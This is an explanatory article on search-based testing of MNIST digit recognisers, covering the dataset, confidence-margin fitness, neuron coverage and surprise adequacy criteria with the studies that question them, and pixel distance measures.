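# Search-based testing of MNIST digit recognisers: how failure-inducing images are generated and what they show about robustness

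## Digit recognisers, MNIST and the testing problem

Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to look for inputs that make a program go wrong. Researchers have applied it to neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Most of the recognisers tested were trained on MNIST, a public collection of digit images from the 1990s. Such a recogniser typically labels more than 99% of unseen test images correctly, but a test generator, which creates new images to expose errors, can still find many digits that the recogniser gets wrong. These errors need some care to interpret because the new images were not written by hand and have no record of which digit they show.

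### The MNIST images

MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The digit appears in light strokes on a black background.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how MNIST was built from two collections held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Census Bureau employees had written one collection and high-school students the other, and the employees' digits were much cleaner. The makers of MNIST mixed the two so that results would not depend on which collection was used for training. They then scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and shifted it to put its centre of mass in the middle of the larger field.

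Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed MNIST's lost preprocessing steps and found a rounding error that puts the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set. Yadav and Bottou also found that just 48 Census employees wrote the digits in 4,999 of the 10,000 test images. Those images are so clean that they add little to the total test error.

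### From pixels to ten scores

Most recognisers in this field are small convolutional networks. The tutorial *Example CNN ConvNet* describes one with 34,826 adjustable weights. Its first layer has 32 filters, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies nine pixel values by the nine weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is large wherever the image contains a certain local pattern, such as an edge. The 32 filters produce 32 grids of 26 by 26 numbers, and a pooling step shrinks each to 13 by 13 by keeping only the largest number in every 2-by-2 block. A second layer applies 64 filters, each covering all 32 grids, and another pooling step leaves 64 grids of 5 by 5. The last layer turns these 1,600 numbers into ten weighted sums, z₀ to z₉, one for each digit.

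The softmax function converts the sums into ten positive scores that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉))

The recogniser's label is the digit with the highest score, and people commonly read that score as the network's confidence. Softmax takes the exponential of each sum, so a modest lead in the sums can produce a score close to 1. If the sum for "5" is 8, the sum for "3" is 5 and the other eight sums are 0, the scores are about 0.95 for "5" and 0.05 for "3". Raising the sum for "5" to 10 lifts its score above 0.99.

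Many testing studies use a version of LeNet, the family of networks that LeCun's group developed at AT&T. Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* presents the version now usually taught, which has two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 61,706 weights. Its output differs from that of the 1998 original, LeNet-5, in which each output unit measured the distance between the network's last internal vector and a fixed template for one digit. LeCun and colleagues preferred this design partly because a recogniser often has to reject marks that are not characters, and the distances to all the templates can be large at once. The softmax scores used with the newer version cannot all be low, because they always sum to 1.

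### What an accuracy above 99% establishes

The tutorial network labels 99.22% of the 10,000 test images correctly, so it makes 78 errors. If the test images are independent draws from some source, the usual 95% interval around an observed error rate ν on n images is roughly ν ± 2√(ν(1−ν)/n). For an error rate of 1%, Yadav and Bottou give this as 100 ± 20 errors. The score is therefore a fairly precise estimate of how often the recogniser errs on new digits from the same pool of writers, processed in the same way.

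Even that estimate has become slightly less reliable, because researchers have compared their methods on the same 10,000 images for decades. MNIST originally had 60,000 test images, but only those 10,000 were distributed. When Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000, a LeNet-5 variant that misclassified 0.82% of the standard test set misclassified 1.08% of the reconstructed images. The ranking of different methods stayed mostly the same.

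A test score is a much weaker measure of how well a recogniser reads digits that the source rarely supplies. The better of the two LeNet-5 versions in the 1998 paper misread 82 test images. LeCun and colleagues judged some of them truly ambiguous, but several were clear to people and written in a style with few training examples. If a recogniser misreads every image in a style that makes up one image in ten thousand, its accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Search-based testing looks for such cases. Because it selects images rather than drawing them at random, the failures it finds do not contradict the 99% score. A recogniser can have a very low error rate on typical digits and still misread an enormous number of possible ones.

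### The space of possible images

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. Almost none of them looks like a digit, so a program that chooses pixel values at random will in practice produce only grey static. An MNIST digit fits in a 20-by-20 box, which means at least 384 pixels in every image are black. Random choice would make all 384 black about once in 10⁹²⁵ attempts. Even if any pixel in the darker half of the range counts as black, the chance is still below 1 in 10¹¹⁵, and that is only for the background, without the strokes of the digit.

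A digit recogniser assigns a digit even to an image of static. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with ordinary software, where a square-root function can reject a negative number. A neural network accepts any array of the right shape, and a classifier of animal pictures will return an animal for a photograph of a car. This happens because the last layer divides the whole space among the known classes, including large regions with no training examples, as *GIM* (2020) illustrates.

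*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports the top scores that a fully connected, non-convolutional MNIST recogniser gave to different kinds of image. They averaged 91% for Gaussian random noise, 92% for letters in printed typefaces, and 86% for real test digits that the network got wrong. Even so, when a correctly labelled test digit was compared with a misread one, the correctly labelled digit had the higher score about 97% of the time. By contrast, *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a network whose neurons respond only within a limited region of the input space. After retraining, it made no prediction for almost all random images. Standard recognisers have no such limit, so a confident label from one is no evidence that an image shows a digit.

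### The oracle problem

A tester must know the correct output for each input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call any procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and they survey ways to automate it. Where none of these suffices, a person has to judge each output. Nobody has a formal specification of what makes an image a 5, so human judgement ultimately decides whether a digit recogniser's output is correct.

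Having a person label every image would be far too slow for a search that tries thousands of them. Test generators instead start from a seed, an image with a known label that the recogniser classifies correctly, and change it a little at a time. They assume that every image derived from the seed still shows the same digit, and record a failure whenever the recogniser outputs a different one. This assumption is safe if the change is a few faint pixels, but it becomes doubtful as the changes grow, because a handwritten 5 can turn into a 6 through a series of small steps.

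An input is *valid*, by Riccio and Tonella's definition, if a person can confidently assign it a label from the task, here any of the ten digits. If the generator closes the lower curve of a 5 until people read it as a 6, the image is valid, but when the recogniser correctly outputs "6", the generator records a failure because the seed was labelled 5. A *label-preserving* input is a valid one in which people still see the expected digit, such as the same 5 with a thicker stroke. A *true failure* is a label-preserving image that the recogniser gets wrong, such as a slanted 5 that people still read as a 5 but the recogniser classifies as a 3.

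Validity is a weaker requirement than realism. A 5 with a grey smear across the background may look unlike anything in MNIST and still be clearly a 5. A failure on a valid image does not necessarily show a fault in the recogniser, because the image may no longer look like the expected digit. Riccio and Tonella found that people still saw the expected digit in 54% to 99% of valid failing MNIST images, depending on the generator.

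### How an evolutionary search works

Fontes and Gay (2022), in *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation*, describe search-based generation as a way to overcome the weakness of random testing, which reaches only a small and uneven part of a large input space. The tester supplies a fitness function, which scores how close an input comes to the goal, and an algorithm, often an evolutionary one, uses the scores to decide what to try next.

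A simple run might start from one seed, again a 5, and make a population of 100 slightly different copies. The algorithm passes each copy through the recogniser and measures its fitness by the confidence margin, which is the score for "5" minus the highest score for any other digit. Most copies have a margin near 0.99, but one with a shorter top bar has 0.90 and one with a longer lower curve has 0.70. The algorithm is more likely to choose copies with low margins as parents. It combines two parents (crossover), perhaps taking the top bar from one and the lower curve from the other, and adds a small random change to the result (mutation). The offspring replace the members of the population with the highest margins, and the cycle repeats. Once a margin drops below zero, the recogniser scores another digit above "5", and the search has found a failure-inducing input.

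The graded score makes this faster than guessing. If the score showed only whether the label was right or wrong, the first hundred copies would all score equally badly, and selection would have no basis for choosing among them. With the margin, the algorithm can favour images that are still classified correctly but are closer to being misclassified.

Usually a tester wants more than one thing, such as a low margin and a small distance from the seed. One way is to add the two numbers with fixed weights, but then someone has to decide in advance how much distance a given drop in margin is worth. Multi-objective search avoids the decision by means of Pareto dominance. When all objectives f₁, …, fₘ are to be as small as possible, image *a* dominates image *b* if fᵢ(*a*) ≤ fᵢ(*b*) for every objective and fᵢ(*a*) < fᵢ(*b*) for at least one. Take three candidates:

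| Image | Confidence margin | Distance from seed |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 |

A dominates B because it is better on both measures. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A has the lower margin and C is closer to the seed. The algorithm keeps both and discards B first. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front, so a run ends with a set of different compromises between margin and distance from the seed.

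### Robustness and generalisation

The same methods can test either robustness or generalisation. Robustness testing checks whether the recogniser gives a known image the same label after a small corruption, such as noise or a change in brightness. Generalisation testing checks how it handles new but plausible digits, like those another writer might have produced.

Riccio and Tonella classify generators that alter raw pixels mostly as tests of robustness. The changes resemble those an attacker would make to fool the recogniser unnoticed, and they seldom occur in use unless the camera is faulty, so these tests are more relevant to security than to everyday function. These generators also stay close to their seed images and leave other kinds of valid digits untested. Generators that change the shape of a pen stroke, or that use a generative model (a network trained to produce images like those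 in its training data), can move further from the seed and still produce images that look like handwriting.

However, the further a generated image is from its seed, the less safe it is to assume that it keeps the seed's label. Changing the shape of a 5 can turn it into another digit, which altering a few pixels almost never does. The most informative tests of how a recogniser handles unfamiliar handwriting are therefore the ones whose failures most need a human check, and raw failure counts are a poor basis for comparing the two kinds of generator.

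### Why researchers still use MNIST

MNIST is a very easy image-recognition task. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports that the best models fail on only a few pathological test images. It also reports that MNIST has been cited more than 30,000 times over two decades and is still in active use. The ease of the task is part of its appeal for testing research. The networks are small, so a search can query them many thousands of times, and people recognise essentially every digit, so human checks are quick and fairly reliable. Digits also consist of a few strokes, so a program can describe and vary them as curves.

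Few other image tasks offer these conveniences. Riccio and Tonella ran the same generators on photographs of house numbers, where colours vary and neighbouring digits intrude, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found no workable equivalent of the stroke description for ImageNet, so they had to leave out the stroke-based generator. The human oracle was also less consistent for house numbers. Two people judging the same generated image agreed on whether it was valid in 93% to 99% of cases for MNIST, depending on the generator, but in only 68% to 76% for house numbers.

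## What guides the search

### The confidence margin

A search guided only by whether each image was misclassified cannot rank the images that the recogniser still classifies correctly. Researchers call such a region of equal fitness a plateau, and *A Generative Neural Network Framework for Automated Software Testing* (2020) lists plateaus among the obstacles to search-based testing. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) calls the same problem neutrality, meaning that a mutation changes the candidate but not its fitness. Nearly every small change to a typical MNIST seed leaves the recogniser's label correct, so a search with only this signal would move at random until it happened to find an error.

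The confidence margin gives the search a slope to follow. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) defines it, for an image *x* with expected label *e*, as

fitness(*x*) = σₑ(*x*) − max σᵢ(*x*), taken over all *i* ≠ *e*

where σₑ is the softmax score for the expected digit and σᵢ the score for digit *i*. The search tries to make this number as small as possible. Suppose the seed is a 5, and one candidate scores 0.62 for "5" and 0.30 for "6", its closest rival. Its margin is 0.32. A mutation changes the scores to 0.41 and 0.47, so the margin is now −0.06 and the search has found a failure. Another mutation of the same parent might give 0.55 and 0.36. That image is still classified correctly, but its margin of 0.19 makes it a better parent than the original.

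The margin also falls when the digit actually turns into another one, so test generators usually combine it with a second objective or a limit on how much an image may differ from its seed.

*DeepHyperion* (2021) uses the same margin for MNIST digits. *DeepMetis* (2021) also uses it, but sets the value to −1 as soon as the recogniser misclassifies the digit. DeepMetis searches for digits that expose mutants, which are deliberately faulty copies of a recogniser, and a narrow failure does this as well as a wide one. The plain margin ranks images higher the more they fail by. DeepMetis scores all failures equally, so its second objective, which rewards images unlike those already in the archive, can decide between them.

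### When the scores saturate

The margin itself becomes flat when the recogniser is very confident. Suppose the last layer's sum for "5" is 25 and the other nine sums are 0. The exact softmax score for "5" is about 10⁻¹⁰ below 1. Networks usually compute in 32-bit arithmetic, where the closest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, so the computer stores a score of exactly 1. A mutation that lowers the sum to 20 brings the image closer to being misclassified, but the stored score and the margin are still 1. Even at a sum of 15, the margin has dropped by only about three millionths.

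*Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) shows the effect in the other direction, using adversarial examples, which are images with small pixel changes designed to make a network err. When an attack kept optimising such an image after the wrong label had reached full confidence, the sums kept growing while the softmax output stayed the same. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) points out that different sums can also produce the same scores. Two digits with sums of 20 each get about 0.5 apiece, and so do two digits with sums of 10 each, if the other sums are near 0. A margin near zero therefore does not show whether the network found strong evidence for both digits or much weaker evidence for both.

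A simple remedy is to subtract the sums instead of the scores, using zₑ − max zᵢ. This difference has the same sign as the margin and does not saturate. In the example above, it falls from 25 to 20 to 15. However, the tester needs access to the layer before the softmax, and the sums have no fixed scale, so a difference of 5 may mean something different in another recogniser.

### Coverage, an idea from code testing

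A search guided by the margin moves towards the nearest error, and repeated runs may keep finding the same kind of error. A search guided by coverage instead tries to exercise parts of the recogniser that earlier tests left idle. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Some fields require full coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-industry standard that requires tests of every statement in software at two critical levels.

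Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because largely the same lines of code process every image and the learned behaviour is in the weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, with neurons in place of statements. For a test set *T*, a set of neurons *N* and a threshold *t*, it is

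NC(*T*, *t*) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* on at least one image in *T*) / |*N*|

A layer of four neurons is enough to show the calculation. The outputs here are scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Neuron | Output on image A | Output on image B |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| n₂ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| n₃ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| n₄ | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.2, image A activates n₁ and n₂, and image B activates n₂ and n₃. Together they cover three of the four neurons, or 75%, so a search guided by coverage would next look for an image that activates n₄. At a threshold of 0.5 the two images cover 50% of the neurons, and at 0.75 they cover 25%.

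Neuron coverage ignores how strongly a neuron responds once it has passed the threshold. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, divide that range into *k* equal sections, and count the sections that the test set reaches:

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

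If the training range of every neuron in the toy layer is 0 to 1 and *k* is 4, there are 16 sections. Image A reaches four of them, one per neuron. Image B reaches three new ones, because its output for n₄ falls in the same section as image A's. Together, the two images cover 7 of the 16 sections, or 44%.

Ma and colleagues call the range of outputs a neuron produces in training its major function region, and everything outside that range its corner-case region. Two further criteria credit tests that reach this corner-case region. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts outputs beyond either end of the range, and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only those above the upper end. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) counts the neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one image.

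These criteria describe sets of images and are much less useful for comparing single ones. In the toy layer, every single image has a KMNC of exactly 4/16, because each neuron's output can fall in only one section. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that in real networks, too, almost all single tests have the same KMNC. A search can still use the criterion by rewarding an image for each section it is the first to reach. But that reward depends on which images came before, and it does not measure whether the new image is closer to an error.

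### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, wanted a measure that could grade individual inputs. They compare the network's activation trace on a new image (the list of neuron outputs) with the traces from the training images. For a recogniser, they use only the training images that received the same label as the new one. An image that the network classifies as a 5 should be compared with other 5s, even if its trace would be ordinary for a 6.

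The likelihood-based version (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new trace α(*x*):

f(*x*) = (1/*m*) × Σ K(α(*x*) − α(*xᵢ*))

LSA(*x*) = −log f(*x*)

The sum runs over *m* training images *xᵢ*, and K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two traces are close. When an image's trace is close to those of many training images, f is high and the surprise is low. The calculation uses one selected layer and leaves out neurons whose output hardly varies.

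The distance-based version (DSA) needs only two distances. The first, dist_a, is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace with the same label. The second, dist_b, is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label.

DSA(*x*) = dist_a / dist_b

If a new image is 3 units from the nearest training 5, and that training image is 6 units from the closest non-5, the surprise is 0.5. Another image 9 units from the same training 5 would have a surprise of 1.5. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) used DSA because LSA needed more computing and tuning. Both take a lot of computing, since the number of distances to calculate grows quadratically. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) presented an equivalent implementation that cut the time by up to 97%, and reproduced part of the original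 results on MNIST.

Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate original test images from adversarial ones using only their surprise values. On MNIST, the classifier scored perfectly for some attacks. Surprise can therefore pick out images that the network processes in an unusual way. However, Kim and colleagues think a good test should be surprising but not too surprising, because inputs with arbitrarily high surprise may be irrelevant to the task. An image of static, for example, may also be very surprising.

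Surprise coverage grades a whole test set. It divides the range from 0 to an upper limit *U* into equal buckets and measures the share that cont
 at least one image. With a limit of 2 and four buckets, images with surprise values of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 occupy two buckets, so coverage is 50%. This rewards test sets that range from familiar to unfamiliar images over those in which every image is extreme. The generator SINVAD instead uses surprise to guide a search through a generative model's latent space.

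### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

A search guided by coverage relies on the assumption that raising coverage tends to produce failures. Early results were encouraging but did not establish this. In *DeepXplore*, the full set of 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which suggested that much of the networks' behaviour was untested. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to existing test sets, found that their coverage criteria could capture the difference, and concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of detecting defects. Their result shows only that images already known to cause failures tend to raise coverage.

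Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, showed that tests can cover every neuron and still miss many failures. With a threshold of 0, two images covered every neuron of LeNet-1, a small MNIST network, and many more failures were found afterwards. They proposed a finer criterion based on combinations of active and inactive neurons in adjacent layers. Across three LeNet networks, 550 generated tests reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% on the new criterion. A finer criterion is harder to satisfy fully, but that alone does not make it a better guide to errors.

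*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers another explanation for the early successes. Coverage-guided tools had often searched for adversarial examples at the same time, and that search was probably what found the failures. The same group's experiments with natural inputs found no correlation between the number of misclassified inputs in a test set and the set's coverage, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022).

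*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared whole networks instead of test sets. Its measures of robustness included the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an attacker must change an image to alter its predicted label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29. None of the other coverage criteria had a significant correlation with robustness on MNIST, although the criteria correlated with one another. These results are evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but they are less direct evidence about search, because a good test set should expose failures in weak and strong networks alike.

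Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested coverage as a search objective most directly, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard attacks that use a network's gradients to find harmful pixel changes, adding a term that rewards more even activation within a layer and so raises neuron coverage. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each across eight networks, four of them trained on MNIST. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network.

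Of the 64 correlations, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from a ten-layer MNIST network under one attack. For a similar five-layer network under the same attack and thresholds, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.18. The coverage score also depended heavily on the threshold. The original images covered 96% of the five-layer network's neurons at a threshold of 0, but only 4% at 0.75.

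Raising coverage also skewed the network's predictions. In one MNIST experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised their coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate many neurons, so making an image resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage.

The failure counts are harder to interpret because the coverage term competes with the attack. As the weight of the coverage term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of the negative correlation probably reflects this competition rather than a harmful effect of coverage itself. Still, any search that devotes effort to coverage faces the same trade-off. Harel-Canada and colleagues advise against making neuron coverage the sole objective and recommend combining several objectives, including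 realistic images and varied outputs.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, finding that higher coverage was not necessarily associated with a better network. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones.

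### Attempts to repair coverage

In response to these doubts, Yuan and colleagues proposed a new criterion in 2023, Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that adding tests can lower the NLC score, which violates a basic property of coverage. For example, if two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

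Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by updating the score only when it rises, but the resulting score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 10.42% on ImageNet and 4.22% on CIFAR-10, but they did not test MNIST.

They also disputed the assumption that a set of failing images should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. A set of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. They recommended judging coverage criteria by whether they help find varied faults, real or artificial.

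Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and identified the assumption behind the generators, that broader coverage makes errors more likely to appear. They list the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's unresolved problems. Researchers are still studying coverage criteria, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to language models.

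Another approach is to combine coverage criteria. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) treats KMNC, NBC and SNAC as separate objectives. These conflict because KMNC increases with outputs inside a neuron's training range, while NBC and SNAC increase with outputs outside it. Each candidate encodes which areas of an image to alter, whether to change their contrast, blur or brightness, and by how much. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best compromises, and a local search refines them within limits on pixel change. The method raised coverage by about 40% on LeNet networks and by about 12% on the larger VGG16. It also produced images that the networks misclassified. Because the main gain is in coverage itself, the study does not settle whether higher coverage is worth pursuing.

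### What coverage-guided fuzzing costs

Fuzzing tools repeatedly mutate images from a queue of seeds and usually keep the mutated images that add coverage. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage criteria and three ways of choosing seeds on MNIST and three other image datasets, a total of 84 set-ups. The mutations include changes in brightness and contrast, blur, fog and rain.

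The criteria differed modestly in coverage but greatly in running time. The fastest, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), uses the centres of the classes in the network's internal representation and took about 128 minutes on average. Likelihood-based surprise coverage took 148 minutes, neuron coverage took almost nine times as long as LSCD, and KMNC took more than two days. Retraining on the generated failures improved accuracy on other fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between criteria.

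The rule for choosing seed images strongly affected how many of them led to failures. TensorFuzz's strategy found failures from 7% of the seeds, DeepHunter's from about 65%, and a rule that spreads mutations more evenly across seeds from about 78%. A tester who wants failures from many different handwritten digits may therefore gain more from changing the seed rule than from changing the coverage criterion.

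All 84 set-ups used some form of coverage, so their similar results do not show that coverage guidance beats mutation without it. Vekariya and colleagues chose not to impose the strict pixel limits common in earlier tools, and they count any misclassification as a failure. Some of the misclassified images may also be hard for people to read.

### Coverage against a direct search

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compares coverage and surprise with a search that optimises the tester's actual goals. It searches for corruptions that sharply reduce a model's accuracy while keeping the inputs close to the originals. The four datasets were Tiny-ImageNet (photographs), QQP (pairs of questions), and HumanEval and MBPP (programming tasks). They did not include MNIST, and the comparison with coverage and surprise used only Tiny-ImageNet.

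Each candidate in this search is a recipe for altering all 10,000 photographs. It sets the strength of speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each at one of six levels from none to severe. There are only 6⁴ = 1,296 possible recipes, so Arif and colleagues could evaluate every one. They found that 27 lie on the true Pareto front for accuracy loss and similarity to the originals. TESTNAV searches for these 27 with NSGA-II, a standard multi-objective evolutionary algorithm.

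Arif and colleagues then used each of seven signals as the sole objective: neuron coverage, SNAC, KMNC, TKNC, LSA, DSA and DeepGini, which favours inputs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. When similarity was measured image by image, TESTNAV found 99.3% of the front on average and KMNC came second with 90.0%, while LSA found 58.1% and TKNC 49.6%. When similarity was measured by comparing the altered and original photographs as two collections, KMNC equalled TESTNAV at 99.3%.

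KMNC's high score may partly reflect the small search space. The search budget allowed 6,480 proposals, five times the number of recipes, so a random search that tried each recipe once would have found the whole front. The low scores for TKNC and LSA are more informative, because they mean that maximising either measure steered the search away from about half of the useful recipes. TESTNAV also had an advantage, since its two objectives define the front that all the methods had to find.

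Speed is a better test of guidance. Arif and colleagues averaged the share of the front found so far across the whole search, which gives earlier discoveries more weight. TESTNAV, a direct multi-objective search, scored 0.704 on Tiny-ImageNet with image-by-image similarity, against 0.510 for random search and 0.540 for a genetic algorithm that merged the two goals into one number. The genetic algorithm did better than TESTNAV on QQP and HumanEval, though, under one of the similarity measures. Maximising accuracy loss alone did badly on all four datasets because it favoured heavily damaged inputs. A digit search that follows the confidence margin alone runs the same risk.

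### Choosing a guide

The confidence margin is the natural choice for finding failures near a given seed, together with an objective or limit that keeps the image close to that seed. The margin directly measures progress towards an error and needs only the recogniser's ten scores. If those scores are stuck at 1, the difference between the sums they are computed from is a better guide. There is little evidence for replacing either measure with neuron coverage, which requires access to internal activations and has no consistent link to failure.

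Surprise is more useful for selecting images than for pushing a search towards extreme surprise values. A tester with thousands of unlabelled digits and time to check a few hundred could choose those few hundred from across the surprise range, provided the training data are available for comparison. Neuron coverage may still help show which neurons a test set has not activated. For that purpose, Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, so that one layer cannot dominate the total. For testing many styles of handwriting, coverage of visible traits such as stroke thickness and slant is easier to interpret than neuron coverage.

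## Measuring the distance between digit images

A search guided by the confidence margin also needs to measure how far an image has moved from its seed, because limiting that distance helps to keep the expected label correct. Test generators also set a minimum distance between stored solutions to stop a run from returning the same failure many times. Afterwards, measuring the distances between failures helps the tester decide how many different ones the run found.

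A distance used to protect the label should be large whenever a change turns one digit into another, even if few pixels change, while a distance used to count failures should be small when two images fail for the same reason, even if one is a shifted copy of the other. Tools often use the same distance for both. *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, which generates images by reshaping pen strokes. DeepJanus uses one pixel distance to keep the two images of a frontier pair close together, to keep pairs in the archive apart, and to measure how far the failures extend.

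### Three pixel distances

The most common distances compare two images pixel by pixel. For images *x* and *y*, the Lp distance is

Lp(*x*, *y*) = (Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, name three versions as the main ones in research on adversarial examples:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
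- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, √Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².
- L∞ is the largest change in any single pixel.

L0 counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes, while L∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel. L2 depends on both the number and size of the changes, so many faint changes can produce the same distance as a few strong ones. None of the three depends on where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way would make the digits unreadable without changing any of the distances.

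Consider three changes to images in which every pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). The first moves a vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 tall, sideways by one pixel, which turns 20 pixels black and 20 white but leaves the digit the same. The second erases 16 white pixels from the left side of an 8, which turns it into a 3. The third lightens every black pixel by 0.2 and darkens every white pixel by 0.2.

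| Change | Digit afterwards | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift a stroke by one pixel | Same | 40 | √40 ≈ 6.3 | 1 |
| Erase 16 pixels of an 8 | 8 becomes 3 | 16 | √16 = 4 | 1 |
| Grey veil of 0.2 | Same | 784 | 0.2 × √784 = 5.6 | 0.2 |

L0 and L2 are both smallest for the erasure, the only change that alters the digit. A search with an L2 limit of 5 would accept the erasure and reject the veil and the shift, which are harmless. An L∞ limit of 0.3 accepts the veil and rejects the erasure, but it also rejects the shift, because any pixel that goes from white to black changes by 1. No limit on any of these distances accepts both harmless changes and rejects the erasure.

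In real MNIST images, L2 and L0 can also place two different digits closer together than two images of the same digit. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) lists the closest pairs of digits with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest pair is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moves it 4.8 from the original, although it still shows a 4. Under L0, a 3 and a 7 differ in only 63 pixels, while the noise changes all 784. L∞ ranks these cases correctly, giving 0.3 for the noise and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.

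Goodfellow therefore prefers L∞ for this purpose, since it prevents an attacker from erasing or drawing part of a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. But an L∞ limit of 0.5 still allows a search to turn every black or white pixel the same mid-grey, which erases the digit. Also, shifting a white stroke by one pixel gives an L∞ distance of 1, more than the 0.76 between that 4 and 9.

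### Structural similarity and learned distances

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images instead of single pixels. For each patch, it multiplies three terms that compare brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] × [(σₓᵧ + C₃) / (σₓσᵧ + C₃)]

Here μ is the mean pixel value in a patch, σ is the standard deviation of those values, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two patches. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. The image's score is the average over all patches. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance.

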